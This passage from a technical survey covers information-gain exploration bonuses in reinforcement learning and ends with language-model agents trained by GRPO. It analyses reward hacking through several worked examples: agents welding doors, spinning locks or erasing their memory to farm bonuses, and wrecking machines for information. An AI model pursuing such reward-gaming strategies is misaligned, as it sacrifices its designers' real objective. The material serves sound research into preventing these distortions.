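A television that shows documentaries, like inspection B, can give an agent many bits of information that don't help with its task. This differs from the noisy-TV problem because the agent can learn facts from the programmes. The information gain is real, so a better estimator would not remove the attraction.

Exploring a place can give an agent useful information even if it finds no reward there. Lidayan and colleagues give the example of an agent that explores a new section of a maze and finds nothing. The agent can now search a smaller area, so the information has positive value. An observer who sees the agent leave an empty corridor cannot tell from this alone whether the visit was a distraction.

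A clear sign that the bonus is distracting the agent is that its model keeps improving while external return stays flat or falls, and it spends its time where there is most detail. If the facts to be learned are fixed and finite, the distraction is temporary, because the agent eventually learns them all, but this may take longer than training lasts. Suppose the bonus is η = 0.01 units of reward per bit. An agent can then earn 10,000 units by reading an archive of a million irrelevant bits, so it can give up to 10,000 units of external reward to do so. At 100 bits per step, reading the archive takes 10,000 steps, and if training ends after 5,000, the agent will still prefer reading to the task.

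### Costly and irreversible experiments

The size of the bonus does not depend on what the agent damages to obtain it. Suppose a lever has a 1% chance of wrecking a machine, which would reduce external return by 50, and otherwise does nothing. Pulling it lowers external return by 0.5 on average and reveals whether the lever is dangerous, which is 0.081 bits of information. The agent pulls the lever whenever the bonus weight η is above 6.2. With η = 7, the expected loss of 0.5 is within the limit of 7 × 0.081 = 0.57, but one agent in a hundred loses 50. A designer might never choose a weight that high, but dividing the bonus by a running median can raise the effective weight that far as the model improves.

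Exploration can be dangerous even without a bonus, if the designer requires a guarantee that the agent will eventually act as well as possible. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) study *asymptotically optimal* agents, whose expected future reward in every computable environment approaches the best still achievable from where they are. They prove that if no course of action in the true environment leads to nearly maximal reward forever, every event either happens or eventually becomes inaccessible to the agent. The agent therefore ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself, and for a capable agent in the real world, being unable to destroy itself would mean a severe loss of ability.

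The proof rests on environments that match all of the agent's experience so far but differ in the future. Suppose the agent tries some course of action only a finite number of times. In one of these environments, the next attempt would bring maximal reward forever. The agent must do well there too, so it has to keep trying that course of action. If each attempt has at least some fixed chance of destroying the agent, repeated attempts eventually will.

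The theorem covers agents that run once, without restarts, and have an exceptionally broad guarantee. A moderately weighted information bonus provides no such guarantee, and an agent with such a bonus can decide that a risk is not worth taking. But two of the agents covered by the theorem, BayesExp and Inq, explore by seeking information. BayesExp explores whenever the expected information gain exceeds a falling threshold, and Inq explores with a probability that depends on the expected gain. Both explore less often as they learn, but they do not stop early enough to stay safe.

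This kind of distortion is likely to show up as rare, large losses, which an average over a few training runs can miss. The incentive ends once the agent has pulled the lever and has nothing more to learn from it, but the damage can be permanent. Comparing the final policy with the best policy still available may then reveal nothing wrong because, as Cohen and colleagues remark about agents in traps, the optimal policy from inside the trap does just as poorly. In a simulator that restores the machine before every episode, the loss ends with the episode.

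### Information that never runs out

The limit ηH applies when the agent is learning about something fixed. If the environment changes, each change creates new uncertainty, and the agent can collect a bonus for removing it. The total information the agent can gain is then limited only by the original entropy plus all the uncertainty the changes add. Resetting the lock before every episode adds at most 0.469 bits each time.

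Even slow change can keep the bonus from falling to zero. In the test problems of Linke and colleagues, the quantities to be predicted drift at random, so learning is never finished. Suppose the unknown mean from the table drifts at every step, with a variance one hundredth of the noise variance. If the agent takes a reading at every step, its gain settles at 0.072 bits per reading. If each reading reduces external reward by 0.05 and η = 1, the best regular schedule is a reading every second step. The agent then loses an average of 0.025 of external reward per step for as long as it runs, whereas with a fixed mean it stopped after 13 readings.

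Some of these readings may help with the task. If the drifting quantity is the goal's position, even an agent without a bonus should measure it regularly. Only the readings that lower total external return are a distortion.

A learning program can produce the same effect in an environment that never changes. Suppose the program estimates a fixed quantity by moving its estimate one tenth of the way toward each new reading. Even after a million readings, the typical change is still about 0.10 times the standard deviation of the noise, so a bonus for the size of the change, one of the measures Linke and colleagues tested, never fades. In a program that instead moves the estimate 1/n of the way at the nth reading, the changes shrink toward zero. The first program is miscalibrated because it treats every reading as though the quantity might have moved.

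Forgetting also renews the bonus. A network that trains mainly on recent experience may lose what it learned about a room while the agent is elsewhere, so the room becomes informative again. The agent can end up revisiting the same few places in turn. The bonus levels off above zero, and external return stays below that of an agent trained without a bonus. A steady bonus can also make the agent postpone a goal that ends the episode.

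### Influence over future beliefs

An agent can sometimes change what it will believe, or what there is to know, instead of learning about the world as it is. Laurent Orseau, a computer scientist who studies theoretical models of general learning agents, argues that knowledge is harder to fake than reward. In a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, he says that knowledge "cannot be faked by manipulating the environment", because the agent already knows whatever it would plant there. The argument follows from Bayes' rule, under which the agent's possible posteriors average back to its prior, so it cannot plan to learn a particular conclusion.

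*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) examines this with a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its own inputs. An agent that maximizes reward can set the reward input to its highest value and leave it there. An agent that seeks knowledge has no reason to use the box, because it learns nothing new from inputs it chose itself.

Orseau's argument depends on what the bonus measures. Suppose the bonus rewards reducing uncertainty about whether the door is locked *now*, and the agent assigns probability 0.9 to its being locked. If the agent welds the door shut, it becomes certain. The entropy of its belief falls by 0.469 bits, and the divergence of its new belief from its old one is 0.152 bits, so either measure gives it a bonus although it has observed nothing. To avoid this, the program should compare the agent's belief after an observation with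 what the agent had predicted for the same moment. The agent predicted that welding would lock the door, so it would receive no bonus.

That correction does not help if the agent can create new uncertainty. Suppose it can spin the lock, leaving it locked or unlocked with equal probability, and then read the sensor. Each reading yields 0.278 bits. With η = 1 and a cost of 0.05 per reading, the agent gains 0.228 of combined reward per cycle and can repeat the cycle forever. A bonus for information about the environment's *rules* would fade, because an agent that knows the odds learns nothing about them from another spin.

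An agent can also be pulled away from its task if its memory can be changed. Orseau and Ring also considered environments that can read and write an agent's memory, and concluded that the agent would generally have difficulty noticing such changes. If an agent can erase the result of inspection A, it can repeat the inspection and receive another bit. At η = 1.2, the bonus exceeds the inspection's penalty of 1 each time, so the total bonus can grow without limit even though the agent never knows more than 1 bit about the prize. A planner that judged each inspection by everything it had ever observed would see no gain in erasing the result, but an agent that learns by trial and error may find that erasing leads to more reward.

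One sign of this distortion is that the agent repeatedly scrambles, resets or simplifies something it has already examined. Spinning the lock and erasing memory cause lasting distortion because the agent can repeat them. The agent gets a bonus only once for welding the door, but the door stays shut.

### Agents with no external reward

As η grows, external reward matters less, and in the limit the agent seeks only information. Orseau described the first such agent in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*. It sought observations it considered improbable. This strategy worked only in environments without randomness, and Orseau acknowledged that in other environments the agent might watch a detuned television forever.

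Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, corrected this with KL-KSA, an agent that maximizes expected information gain about which environment it is in. They proved that it does not count noise as information, avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, and learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take. The last result is stronger than what a reward-maximizing Bayesian agent achieves. Leike and Hutter (2015) explain in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* that such an agent learns how well its own policy does but, in general, not what other actions would have led to.

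These results concern an ideal agent. When the agent's hypotheses include all computable environments, no program can calculate its choices exactly. Leike and Hutter prove that, for a finite lifetime, a program can approximate nearly optimal choices ever more closely, but cannot determine when the approximation is close enough.

Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, ran approximate versions in small mazes. The standard maze was a 10-by-10 grid of tiles. One tile held a dispenser that gave 100 points with probability 0.75 at each step, so an agent that stayed there would earn 75 points per step on average. An agent lost 1 point for each step onto an empty tile.

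In one version, the agent knew everything except the dispenser's location. There were at most 100 possible locations, so it could gain no more than 6.6 bits of information. Once KL-KSA found the dispenser, it had nothing left to learn and wandered at random. The agents that sought improbable observations stayed at the dispenser because its random payouts were the only noise in the maze. They therefore happened to be in the right place to earn external reward.

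In the other version, the agent had a separate belief about the contents of each tile, including how often a dispenser there would give a reward. KL-KSA found the dispenser early, ignored it and kept exploring. By step 440 it had discovered more than 90% of the maze and was still gaining information from tiles it had already visited, because these beliefs included continuous unknowns. Between steps 172 and 440 alone, staying at the dispenser would have earned about 20,000 points.

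Such an agent would sacrifice anything it could not learn from. It avoids an inescapable trap because it could learn nothing more inside, so the proof covers only losses that also end learning. The agent has no reason to avoid a place where external reward is zero forever but new things keep happening, or to preserve a machine it already understands if taking it apart would reveal one more bit of information. It may also enter a trap that it only suspects, when the expected information is worth the risk. The result of Orseau and colleagues can therefore be consistent with the theorem about BayesExp and Inq, which use the same information-seeking policy when they explore.

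### Reward hacking and slow learning

Lidayan and colleagues define *reward hacking* as converging to behavior that maximizes the combined reward to the detriment of the real reward. An agent that has not yet learned the task does not meet this definition, even if its external return is equally low.

The two-door task shows how to tell a learning failure from reward hacking. Suppose two agents have chosen inspection B for thousands of episodes, with a new prize location and a new irrelevant number each time. The first trained with η = 0.1. Its combined return is 5.8, but inspection A would give it 9.1, so the learning program has failed to maximize the agent's own objective, perhaps because the agent has never tried opening the door that inspection A indicates. The second trained with η = 1. Its combined return is 13, compared with 10 for A, so it has learned what the designer's formula rewards,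 and this is reward hacking. More training may help the first agent, but it will only make the second choose B more consistently. At η = 0.6, the combined returns of the two inspections are so close that a learning program may settle on B in one run and A in the next.

The definition does not cover every loss. An agent that reads an archive of irrelevant facts and then returns to its task has not converged on reading, so the distortion is temporary. An agent that wrecks a machine to learn about a lever permanently loses the external reward, but it may afterwards follow the best policy still possible. The patrols and the spinning lock fit the definition because the agent can continue them indefinitely. An agent with a miscalibrated model also fails to gain information, because it maximizes a faulty estimate of information gain. The caterpillar that rightly never looks at the bush is neither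 hacking its reward nor learning slowly, because it gave up no expected external return.

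## Combining the bonus with the external reward

### Fixed and decaying weights

The simplest way to combine the two rewards is to choose η once and keep it fixed throughout training. The entropy bound covers only agents that reason and plan perfectly. For other agents, a fixed η guarantees nothing about the external objective, so the designer has to find a suitable value by trial. In 2022, Chen, Hong and colleagues trained agents on 61 Atari games with the RND bonus, using the single weight that worked best across games (*Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*). The probability that an agent with the bonus outscored one without it was 0.49 on average. The bonus helped greatly in Montezuma's Revenge but hurt performance in James Bond, where rewards are easier to find.

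Tuning η separately for each game did not solve the problem. In a smaller set of games, a bonus about as large as the external reward helped in James Bond but lowered the score in Yars' Revenge. The best weight was also hard to predict. Although exploration is supposed to be easy in James Bond, a bonus larger than the external reward worked better there than a smaller one.

A decaying weight falls to zero on a schedule. Once η is zero, the agent trains on the external objective alone, so the bonus can no longer make a worse policy look better. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) points out that this protects the best policy only by removing the bonus from part of the training, so the designer has to trade the bonus's benefits against its harm. In the two-door task, if η falls steadily from 1 to 0 over 1,000 episodes and each episode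 has a new irrelevant number, an agent that plans well for the combined reward makes the useless inspection B until η drops below 4/7. This takes about 430 episodes and loses about 1,700 units of external reward. A faster schedule would reduce this loss, but in a sparse-reward task the weight might reach zero before the agent had found any reward. Dividing the bonus by a running median can also undo the schedule, because the effective weight stays the same if the median falls as fast as η.

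### Adjusting the weight to the information gained

Sukhija, Coros and colleagues (2024), in *MAXINFORL*, let the program adjust η during training. Their method, MaxInfoRL, extends soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for continuous control that also rewards the agent for varying its actions. In each state s, the program looks for the policy π with the highest average of

Q(s, a) − α₁ ln π(a | s) + η × I(s, a)

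where Q is the estimated long-run return of action a, including later bonuses, and α₁ sets the reward for varied actions. I is an upper limit on the information gain, which the program calculates from the disagreement within an ensemble:

I(s, a) = Σ ln(1 + v/n)

Here v is the variance of the ensemble's predictions and n is the variance of the noise. The sum has one term for each dimension of the next state and one for the external reward, so the agent receives a bonus for learning about either.

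The program sets η by comparing the current policy with a copy that follows it slowly. η rises if the current policy would gain less information than the copy and falls if it would gain more. This prevents exploration from collapsing suddenly, but the rule does not include the external reward. In the two-door task, once the policy and its copy both choose inspection B, they gain the same amount of information, so η does not change, however much external reward the agent is losing.

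Sukhija and colleagues prove that, if the rewards and bonuses are bounded, repeatedly evaluating and improving the policy leads to the best policy for the combined objective. This guarantee does not prevent the wrong behaviour if the combined objective favours it.

The experimental results are better than the guarantee. Sukhija and colleagues tested MaxInfoRL on simulated control tasks, with five runs per method, and found that it matched or beat every alternative they tried. Some tasks penalized large movements, which can lead an agent to stay still and never discover that moving can increase its reward. SAC did poorly on these tasks, while MaxInfoRL explored enough to solve them. Combined with an algorithm that learns from camera images, MaxInfoRL also achieved what they believed were the highest returns so far for a model-free method on three humanoid tasks. On a task that only required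 the humanoid to stand, it learned slightly later than SAC.

These tasks hardly test for distraction, because most of what the agent can learn concerns the body it has to control. The program also normalizes the bonus, so it may not fade as the ensemble learns. Training the ensemble increased the time for 100,000 steps from 17 to 39 minutes in one implementation and from 5.6 to 7.3 minutes in a faster one.

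### Requiring the best external return

Chen and colleagues adjust the weight according to external return. Their method, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), starts from a constrained problem:

maximize the combined return, subject to J(π) = the highest possible J

where J(π) is the external return of policy π. If the program could solve this exactly, the bonus would only break ties between policies that are equally good at the task. In the two-door task, the agent would choose inspection A at any weight.

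The highest possible J is unknown, so the program trains a second policy on external reward alone and uses its return as the target. The combined policy maximizes

(1 + α) × external reward + η₀ × bonus

which is equivalent to a bonus weight of η₀/(1 + α). Training alternates between the two policies:

1. The combined policy collects experience, from which the program improves the external policy.
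2. When progress stops, the external policy collects experience, from which the program improves the combined policy.
3. When progress stops again, the program updates α and returns to the first step.

The update is

α ← α − β × [J(combined policy) − J(external policy)]

where β is a step size. If the combined policy earns less external reward than the external policy, α rises and the bonus loses influence. Each policy learns from the other's experience, which works only if the two behave similarly, so the program limits how far they can differ.

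Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid. The agent earns external reward at the top, while dots in a corridor at the bottom move every episode, so they keep producing a novelty bonus. Over five runs, an agent with a fixed bonus weight was distracted by the dots and did worse than one without a bonus. EIPO did best. Its α fell during the first half-million steps, which strengthened the bonus, and rose after about a million, once the agent had found the external reward.

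On the 61 Atari games, EIPO had a 0.65 probability of outscoring the agent without a bonus and a 0.59 probability of outscoring the agent with a decaying weight. In most games α rose during training, but in some it fell. In Carnival, for example, the score jumped near the end of training as the bonus regained influence. A schedule that only reduces the weight would have prevented this. In the hard games where the fixed bonus had helped, EIPO still scored about as well on average as the best fixed-weight version. All these results use the RND bonus, and the gains were less consistent when EIPO used the ICM bonus instead.

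The constraint depends on the quality of the external policy that supplies its target. When Sukhija and colleagues added EIPO's rule to SAC and tested it on the tasks that penalize movement, the bonus weight quickly fell to zero and the agent explored too little, probably because the external policy had learned to stay still. Exploring would then earn less external reward than staying still, so the rule would suppress the exploration that could have revealed a better policy.

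### A separate policy for exploring

Another approach is to train one policy on the bonus and another on the external reward, and to keep only the second when training ends. This separates the two rewards more fully than using separate value estimates, where the agent still acts on their sum. The bonus influences which experience the agent collects but is never part of the final policy's reward, so it needs no weight and cannot change what that policy is trained to maximize. The agent still loses external reward while the policy trained on the bonus is in control, and that policy can still wreck a machine.

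Sukhija and colleagues tested two schedules. In the simpler one, the exploring policy acts for the first quarter of training and the external policy for the rest. The other, ε-MaxInfoRL, switches to the exploring policy with a probability ε that falls over time. The exploring policy then acts for at least 32 steps, because switching at every step worked worse in a pendulum task. ε-MaxInfoRL often did as well as the main method, but it requires training two policies and choosing a schedule for ε.

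They also prove a guarantee for the second schedule in a bandit problem with a continuous range of options and a smooth reward function. At step t, the agent tries the option it is most uncertain about with probability

ε = t^(2a − 1)

where a is between ¼ and ½, and otherwise picks the option with the highest estimated reward. With a = ⅓, ε is 0.1 at step 1,000 and 0.01 at step 1,000,000. For common types of smooth function, the average loss per step compared with the best option approaches zero. An agent that stops exploring after a fixed number of steps has no such guarantee, since it may settle on the wrong option and never correct the mistake. Sukhija and colleagues have not extended the proof to tasks in which actions change the state.

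In such tasks, the exploring policy may collect experience that teaches the external policy little about its own task, for example by spending its time on an archive of irrelevant facts. Chen and colleagues tested a version of this approach in which a penalty keeps the two policies similar. In the games where a bonus helps, this version's average score was 1.5 on a scale relative to the agent without a bonus, compared with 385 for a single policy trained on the sum of the bonus and the external reward. The average of 385 is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 86 to 757, but even the lower end is far above 1.5.

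### Why potential-based bonuses cancel

Potential-based shaping leaves the weight alone and restricts the form of the bonus. The designer gives every state a score Φ, called its *potential*, and the bonus for moving from s to s′ is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode of N steps, the discounted sum of these bonuses is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(N−1)[γΦ(s_N) − Φ(s_(N−1))]

Each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same discount. These terms cancel, leaving

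γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

For example, with γ = 0.9 and potentials of 0, 2, 1 and 3, the bonuses are 1.8, −1.1 and 1.7. Their discounted sum is 1.8 − 0.99 + 1.377 = 2.187, which equals 0.9³ × 3.

The agent cannot change Φ(s₀), the potential of the state it starts from. If the task never ends and γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the other term shrinks to zero. The bonus then changes the return of every policy by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged at any η. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved this in 1999, both for endless tasks and for tasks that always end in the same final state. In a well-known failure, a program that learned to ride a simulated bicycle received a bonus for moving toward a goal but no penalty for moving away, so it rode in circles. With a potential-based bonus, it would have lost as much on each circle as it gained, apart from the effect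 of discounting.

When an episode can end in different states, the final term depends on the policy. Suppose γ = 1, η = 1 and the starting potential is 0. One policy ends at the goal, with an external reward of 1 and a potential of 0. Another ends in a library, with no external reward and a potential of 3. Their combined returns are 1 and 3, so the agent prefers the library. In 2017, Marek Grześ proposed setting the potential to zero at the end of every episode. The last bonus then subtracts any remaining potential, which reduces the library policy's return to 0.

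### Converting an existing bonus

Most exploration bonuses do not start out as differences in potential. The 2024 paper by Forbes and colleagues gives a method for converting them, called Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation (PBIM). The agent receives its usual bonus at every step except the last, where the program subtracts everything the agent has collected, adjusted for discounting. With γ = 0.9 and bonuses of 1, 0.5 and 0.2, the deduction at the fourth step is

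1/0.9³ + 0.5/0.9² + 0.2/0.9 = 2.21

which is worth 0.9³ × 2.21 = 1.61 at the start, exactly as much as the three bonuses.

At any point in the episode, the deduction for future bonuses cancels those bonuses. Only the deduction for past bonuses remains, and the agent can no longer change it, so the best policy is the same as without the bonus. The proof requires that a bonus not depend on actions the agent takes later. Information gain meets this condition, but some bonuses for influence over the future do not.

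An agent that planned perfectly would ignore such a bonus, because the discounted total of the bonus and its deduction is always zero. The bonus can only help a learner that has not yet connected the deduction with the behaviour that led to it. Forbes and colleagues use this deliberately, by putting the deduction as late as possible. But a late deduction can be very large. In an episode of 640 steps with γ = 0.995, the deduction for a bonus from the first step is about 25 times the bonus. A late deduction may also teach the agent that states near the end of an episode are bad, though these are often the states it should explore. A normalized version therefore subtracts the running average of past bonuses from each new one.

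In *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) generalize the method so that the program can take back each bonus earlier, for instance D steps after the agent receives it. They tested this in an 8-by-8 grid where the agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal as quickly as possible. The original bonus was η/n for the nth visit to a position within an episode. The results below are for η = 0.025 and γ = 0.995.

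| Bonus | Training steps until the agent reliably reached the goal | Average episode length afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | never | 635 |
| Original bonus | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| Deducted at the end | never | 635 |
| Deducted at the end, normalized | 1.26 million | 51.2 |
| Deducted after 10 steps | 1.18 million | 37.6 |
| Deducted after 10 steps, normalized | 1.19 million | 38.0 |
| Deducted after 1 step | 5.86 million | 35.7 |
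| Deducted after 1 step, normalized | 1.67 million | 37.5 |

With the original bonus, the agent took about 25 steps longer than necessary, because it could collect more of the bonus by delaying its arrival. Most of the converted bonuses removed the delay and sped up learning. With one of them, however, the agent never learned to reach the goal, even though all the converted versions have the same guarantee, because the guarantee covers only which policy is best and not whether the agent finds it. The choice of D also matters a great deal, and there is no general rule for it. These figures seem to come from one training run per method, divided among 16 parallel processes, so small differences mean little.

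In a second task, the agent had to walk along a cliff to a goal 13 moves away. Without a bonus, it learned to do this in about 500 episodes. With the original RND bonus, it took about 4,000. With the normalized conversions, the agent learned about as quickly as it did without a bonus.

### Potentials that depend on what the agent has learned

A potential based only on the current state cannot represent knowledge. Lidayan and colleagues therefore let the potential ϕ depend on the whole history h, so that the bonus is

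F = γϕ(h′) − ϕ(h)

They prove two theorems about such bonuses. The first concerns the choice of a learning algorithm, as in meta-reinforcement learning, and treats the Bayes-adaptive decision process as the problem to solve. The potentials cancel as before, so every algorithm's combined return is its external return minus the same constant, ϕ(h₀). An algorithm that learns optimally for the combined reward therefore also learns optimally for the external reward. They also argue for the converse. For a bonus of any other form, they construct a task in which the bonus reverses the choice between two actions.

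The cancellation works only if γ^N ϕ(h_N) approaches zero as N grows, which a bounded potential ensures when γ is below 1. The theorem as stated omits this condition, but without it every bonus would count as potential-based, and the theorem would not distinguish between them. This is because a history contains everything that has happened, so an unbounded potential could be defined as a running total of any bonus, suitably rescaled.

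A planner that looks only k steps ahead leaves part of the potential uncancelled. Lidayan and colleagues show that its loss is at most

2γ^k × [ϕ_max + γR_max/(1 − γ)]

where ϕ_max and R_max are the largest sizes of the potential and of the external reward. With γ = 0.99, ϕ_max = 10 and R_max = 1, the limit is 0.009 for a planner that looks 1,000 steps ahead. For one that looks 100 steps ahead it is 80, which is almost useless because no policy can earn more than 100.

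One experiment tested the first theorem by training a neural network to play a two-armed bandit whose arms paid off with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. The network had ten pulls to find and use the better arm before the arms were shuffled. Without a bonus, it learned only gradually to stop trying both arms so often. With a bonus based on a potential, the number of times it had pulled whichever arm paid off first, it learned the best strategy sooner, on average over ten runs. When the same number was used directly as the bonus, the network never learned the best strategy, because the bonus rewarded it for staying with the worse arm if that arm happened to pay off first.

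The second theorem covers ordinary reinforcement learning, where the program looks for a good policy in one environment. It has three conditions:

- The potential is bounded.
- The potential never decreases at any point in training.
- All episodes have the same length.

Under these conditions, for any margin, however small, there is a point in training after which the policy with the highest combined return is within that margin of the best external return. The proof starts from the final term, γ^N ϕ, because policies' total bonuses differ only in that term. The potential ϕ never decreases and has an upper limit, so it must eventually level off. After that, the policy the agent follows can gain almost nothing from the potential, and no alternative can lower it, so the bonus can no longer make up for a real loss of external return. The theorem sets no limit on how long this takes.

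The condition on episode length matters even after the potential has stopped changing. At a constant potential of 10 and γ = 0.99, the bonus is 0.99 × 10 − 10 = −0.1 per step. Over 200 steps, the discounted total is −8.7, but an agent that ends the episode after 100 steps loses only 6.3. The agent therefore has a reason to finish early, even if that is bad for the task. Lidayan and colleagues correct for this by adding the bonuses for the missing steps when an episode ends early.

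An experiment with 100 levers, one of which gives a reward of 10, illustrates the theorem. The potential is the number of different levers the agent has tried. Over 32 runs, agents with a bonus based on this potential tried more levers than agents that explored only at random, and still learned to pull the right lever every time. Agents with a bonus for varied recent choices kept switching between the right lever and others.

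In MountainCar, where the agent loses 1 for every step it takes to leave the valley, they compared three bonuses over ten runs each:

| Bonus | Result |
|---|---|
| Current distance from the bottom of the valley | The agent explored further early on, then learned to avoid the goal and keep collecting the bonus |
| Change in potential, with the current distance as the potential | The agent did not avoid the goal, but learned no faster |
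| Change in potential, with the greatest distance so far as the potential | The agent reached the goal sooner and did not learn to avoid it |

The second bonus probably failed to help because the car has to roll back to build up speed, and each time it does, the agent loses the bonus it gained on the way up. Rolling back doesn't reduce the greatest distance reached so far, so an agent rewarded for that distance loses nothing. These results are encouraging, but a designer has to know that distance is useful in this task. Information gain is attractive because it doesn't require such knowledge.

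### Whether to take the bonus back at the end of an episode

Lidayan and colleagues object to the final deduction that Forbes and colleagues use. They consider it inappropriate to reduce the value of an agent's knowledge to zero when an episode ends, because what the agent observed may still be useful in the next one.

Taking the bonus back at the end of an episode protects the agent from distraction but can also remove an incentive it needs. In a variant of the two-door task, the prize stays behind the same door in every episode and only inspection A is available. As before, a certainty-equivalent agent inspects only if η is above 1. After one inspection, it can collect the prize of 10 in every later episode. If the agent foresees that the program will take the bonus back at the end of the episode, it never inspects and earns 6 each time.

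If the prize moves before every episode, the knowledge is worthless afterwards, and taking back the bonus does no harm in later episodes. Lidayan and colleagues also take it back in their own bandit test, by setting the potential to zero after the tenth pull. This is consistent with their objection, because the arms are then shuffled and what the agent has learned about them is no longer useful. Whether to take back the bonus therefore depends on how long the knowledge stays useful. Taking it back also keeps the best policy unchanged from the first episode, whereas without this deduction the second theorem guarantees the same only approximately, and only late in training.

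### Information gain as a potential

Information gain can take the form of a potential if ϕ is the agent's certainty, defined as minus the entropy H of its belief. At γ = 1, the bonus for each observation is the reduction in entropy, and the bonuses along a path add up to

H at the start − H at the end

The total bonus depends only on the agent's first and last beliefs, however uncertain it becomes in between. This also means the agent gains no bonus by spinning the lock and reading it again, provided the program subtracts increases in entropy. Each spin makes the agent less certain and lowers the total by as much as the next reading raises it.

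Bayesian surprise does not cancel in this way. If the sensor at the locked door reads "unlocked" and then "locked", the agent returns to its original belief. The entropy reductions add up to zero, but the surprises add up to 0.415 bits. If the readings come in the opposite order, the surprises add up to 0.146 bits. Changes in a score assigned to each belief could not produce both totals, because the agent starts and ends with the same belief in either order.

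When the discount factor γ is below 1, even the entropy reductions no longer cancel. The agent gains more by learning something now than later, so it may hurry to collect information it does not need yet. To restore the cancellation, the bonus has to be H − γH′, where H and H′ are the entropies before and after the observation.

Cancellation along the path does not remove the distortion, because the final belief depends on what the agent did. In the two-door task at η = 1, the agent still prefers inspection B. If the irrelevant number changes before the next episode, the agent's entropy goes back up by 8 bits. Subtracting this increase acts like a final deduction and removes the preference for B, but if the program ignores the increase, the distortion lasts.

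The second theorem requires a potential that never decreases. Lidayan and colleagues say that its conditions naturally include information gain, but the locked door is a counterexample, even when the unknown quantities stay fixed throughout training. Certainty rises on average under the agent's own probabilities, but the theorem concerns what happens in the actual environment. If the door is unlocked, an accurate sensor will tend to read "unlocked", which at first makes the agent less certain, so a bonus for entropy reduction will discourage the agent from using the sensor. The proof does not rule out that the agent permanently stops using it.

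One remedy is to set the potential to the agent's highest certainty so far, just as the MountainCar bonus uses the greatest distance so far. This potential never decreases, and it is bounded if there are finitely many hypotheses. The agent then receives no penalty for the reading "unlocked", and it receives a bonus only when it becomes more certain than ever before. However, an agent that was once almost certain of something false receives very little bonus for correcting its mistake.

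The running total of Bayesian surprise can also serve as the potential, which at γ = 1 makes the bonus equal to the surprise itself. This total never decreases either. It almost surely levels off if the unknown is fixed and has finite entropy, and the prior gives the true environment a positive probability. The theorem then adds little to the entropy bound, which already implies that the distortion eventually fades. If someone keeps resetting the lock, the total grows without limit and the theorem does not apply.

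Continuous unknowns cause a further problem, because certainty about them has no upper limit. For neural networks, Lidayan and colleagues suggest a potential based on the best accuracy the model has reached so far on a fixed set of transitions, which measures learning and has an upper limit. They tested it, together with an ordinary potential for unfamiliar states, in a row of eight states with a noisy TV near the start and a reward of 1 at the far end. Over 20 runs, agents with a strong prediction-error bonus watched the TV instead of collecting the reward, while agents with the two potentials found the reward sooner than agents without a bonus. The world was small enough that the designers could easily choose transitions that represented what the agent needed to learn. In a larger one, the designer would have to update the set as the agent explores, and keep it fixed long enough between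 updates for the potential to level off.

| Method | What it guarantees for the external objective | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight | Nothing beyond the entropy bound | Tuning for each task |
| Weight that decays to zero | The agent ends up training on external reward alone | A schedule that may end exploration too early or too late |
| MaxInfoRL (Sukhija and colleagues) | Nothing, since η does not respond to external return | An ensemble, and up to 2.3 times the training time |
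| EIPO (Chen and colleagues) | The best external return if solved exactly; in practice, only a comparison with a second learned policy | A second policy, and too little exploration if that policy is stuck |
| Separate exploring policy | The final policy trains on external reward alone | A second policy, external reward lost during exploration, and possibly unsuitable experience |
| History-based potential that is bounded and never decreases (Lidayan and colleagues) | The best policy for the combined reward is eventually almost the best for the external reward | No limit on how long this takes; episodes of different lengths need a correction |
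| State-based potential, set to zero at the end | The best policy is unchanged at any weight | A useful potential, which the designer has to supply |
| Converted bonus with deductions (Forbes and colleagues) | The best policy is unchanged at any weight, if bonuses do not depend on later actions | Deductions that can slow learning or remove a useful incentive |

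## Information rewards for language-model agents

Since 2025, researchers have also used information rewards to train language-model agents that search the web, call other programs or question a user over many turns. Such an agent usually receives a single reward at the end, for instance 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Most of the new methods reward only information about the correct answer. This removes much of the agent's incentive to gather irrelevant facts, but it limits the methods to tasks where the training program already has the correct answer.

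### When every attempt scores the same

Many of these agents learn by Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question, the program samples a group of attempts from the model and gives each one an *advantage*:

advantage = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

It then makes the text of attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the text of the others less likely. If all the attempts have the same score, every advantage is zero and the program learns nothing from the question. An agent that succeeds 5% of the time will fail every attempt in a group of five with probability 0.95⁵ = 0.77, and every attempt in a group of 16 with probability 0.44.

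*InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports how often all five attempts at a task received the same external reward early in training. With a 7-billion-parameter model, this happened in 31% of groups of attempts on a programming benchmark and 76% on a customer-service benchmark.

A group with one success has the opposite problem. If one of 16 attempts succeeds, its advantage is 3.87 and each failure's is −0.26. GRPO applies the 3.87 to everything the agent wrote in the successful attempt, including any useless searches, and the −0.26 to any good searches in the failed attempts.

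### Rewarding progress toward a known answer

The usual remedy is to reward each turn for making the correct answer more probable:

reward for turn t = ln p(answer | history after turn t) − ln p(answer | history before turn t)

To measure p, the program places the correct answer after the history and reads the probability the model assigns to it. The model doesn't have to produce the answer. If a search raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.4, the reward is ln 4 = 1.39 nats.

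The locked-door example shows how this relates to information gain. The table gives the reward in bits for each reading and each true state of the door, with the same belief and sensor as before.

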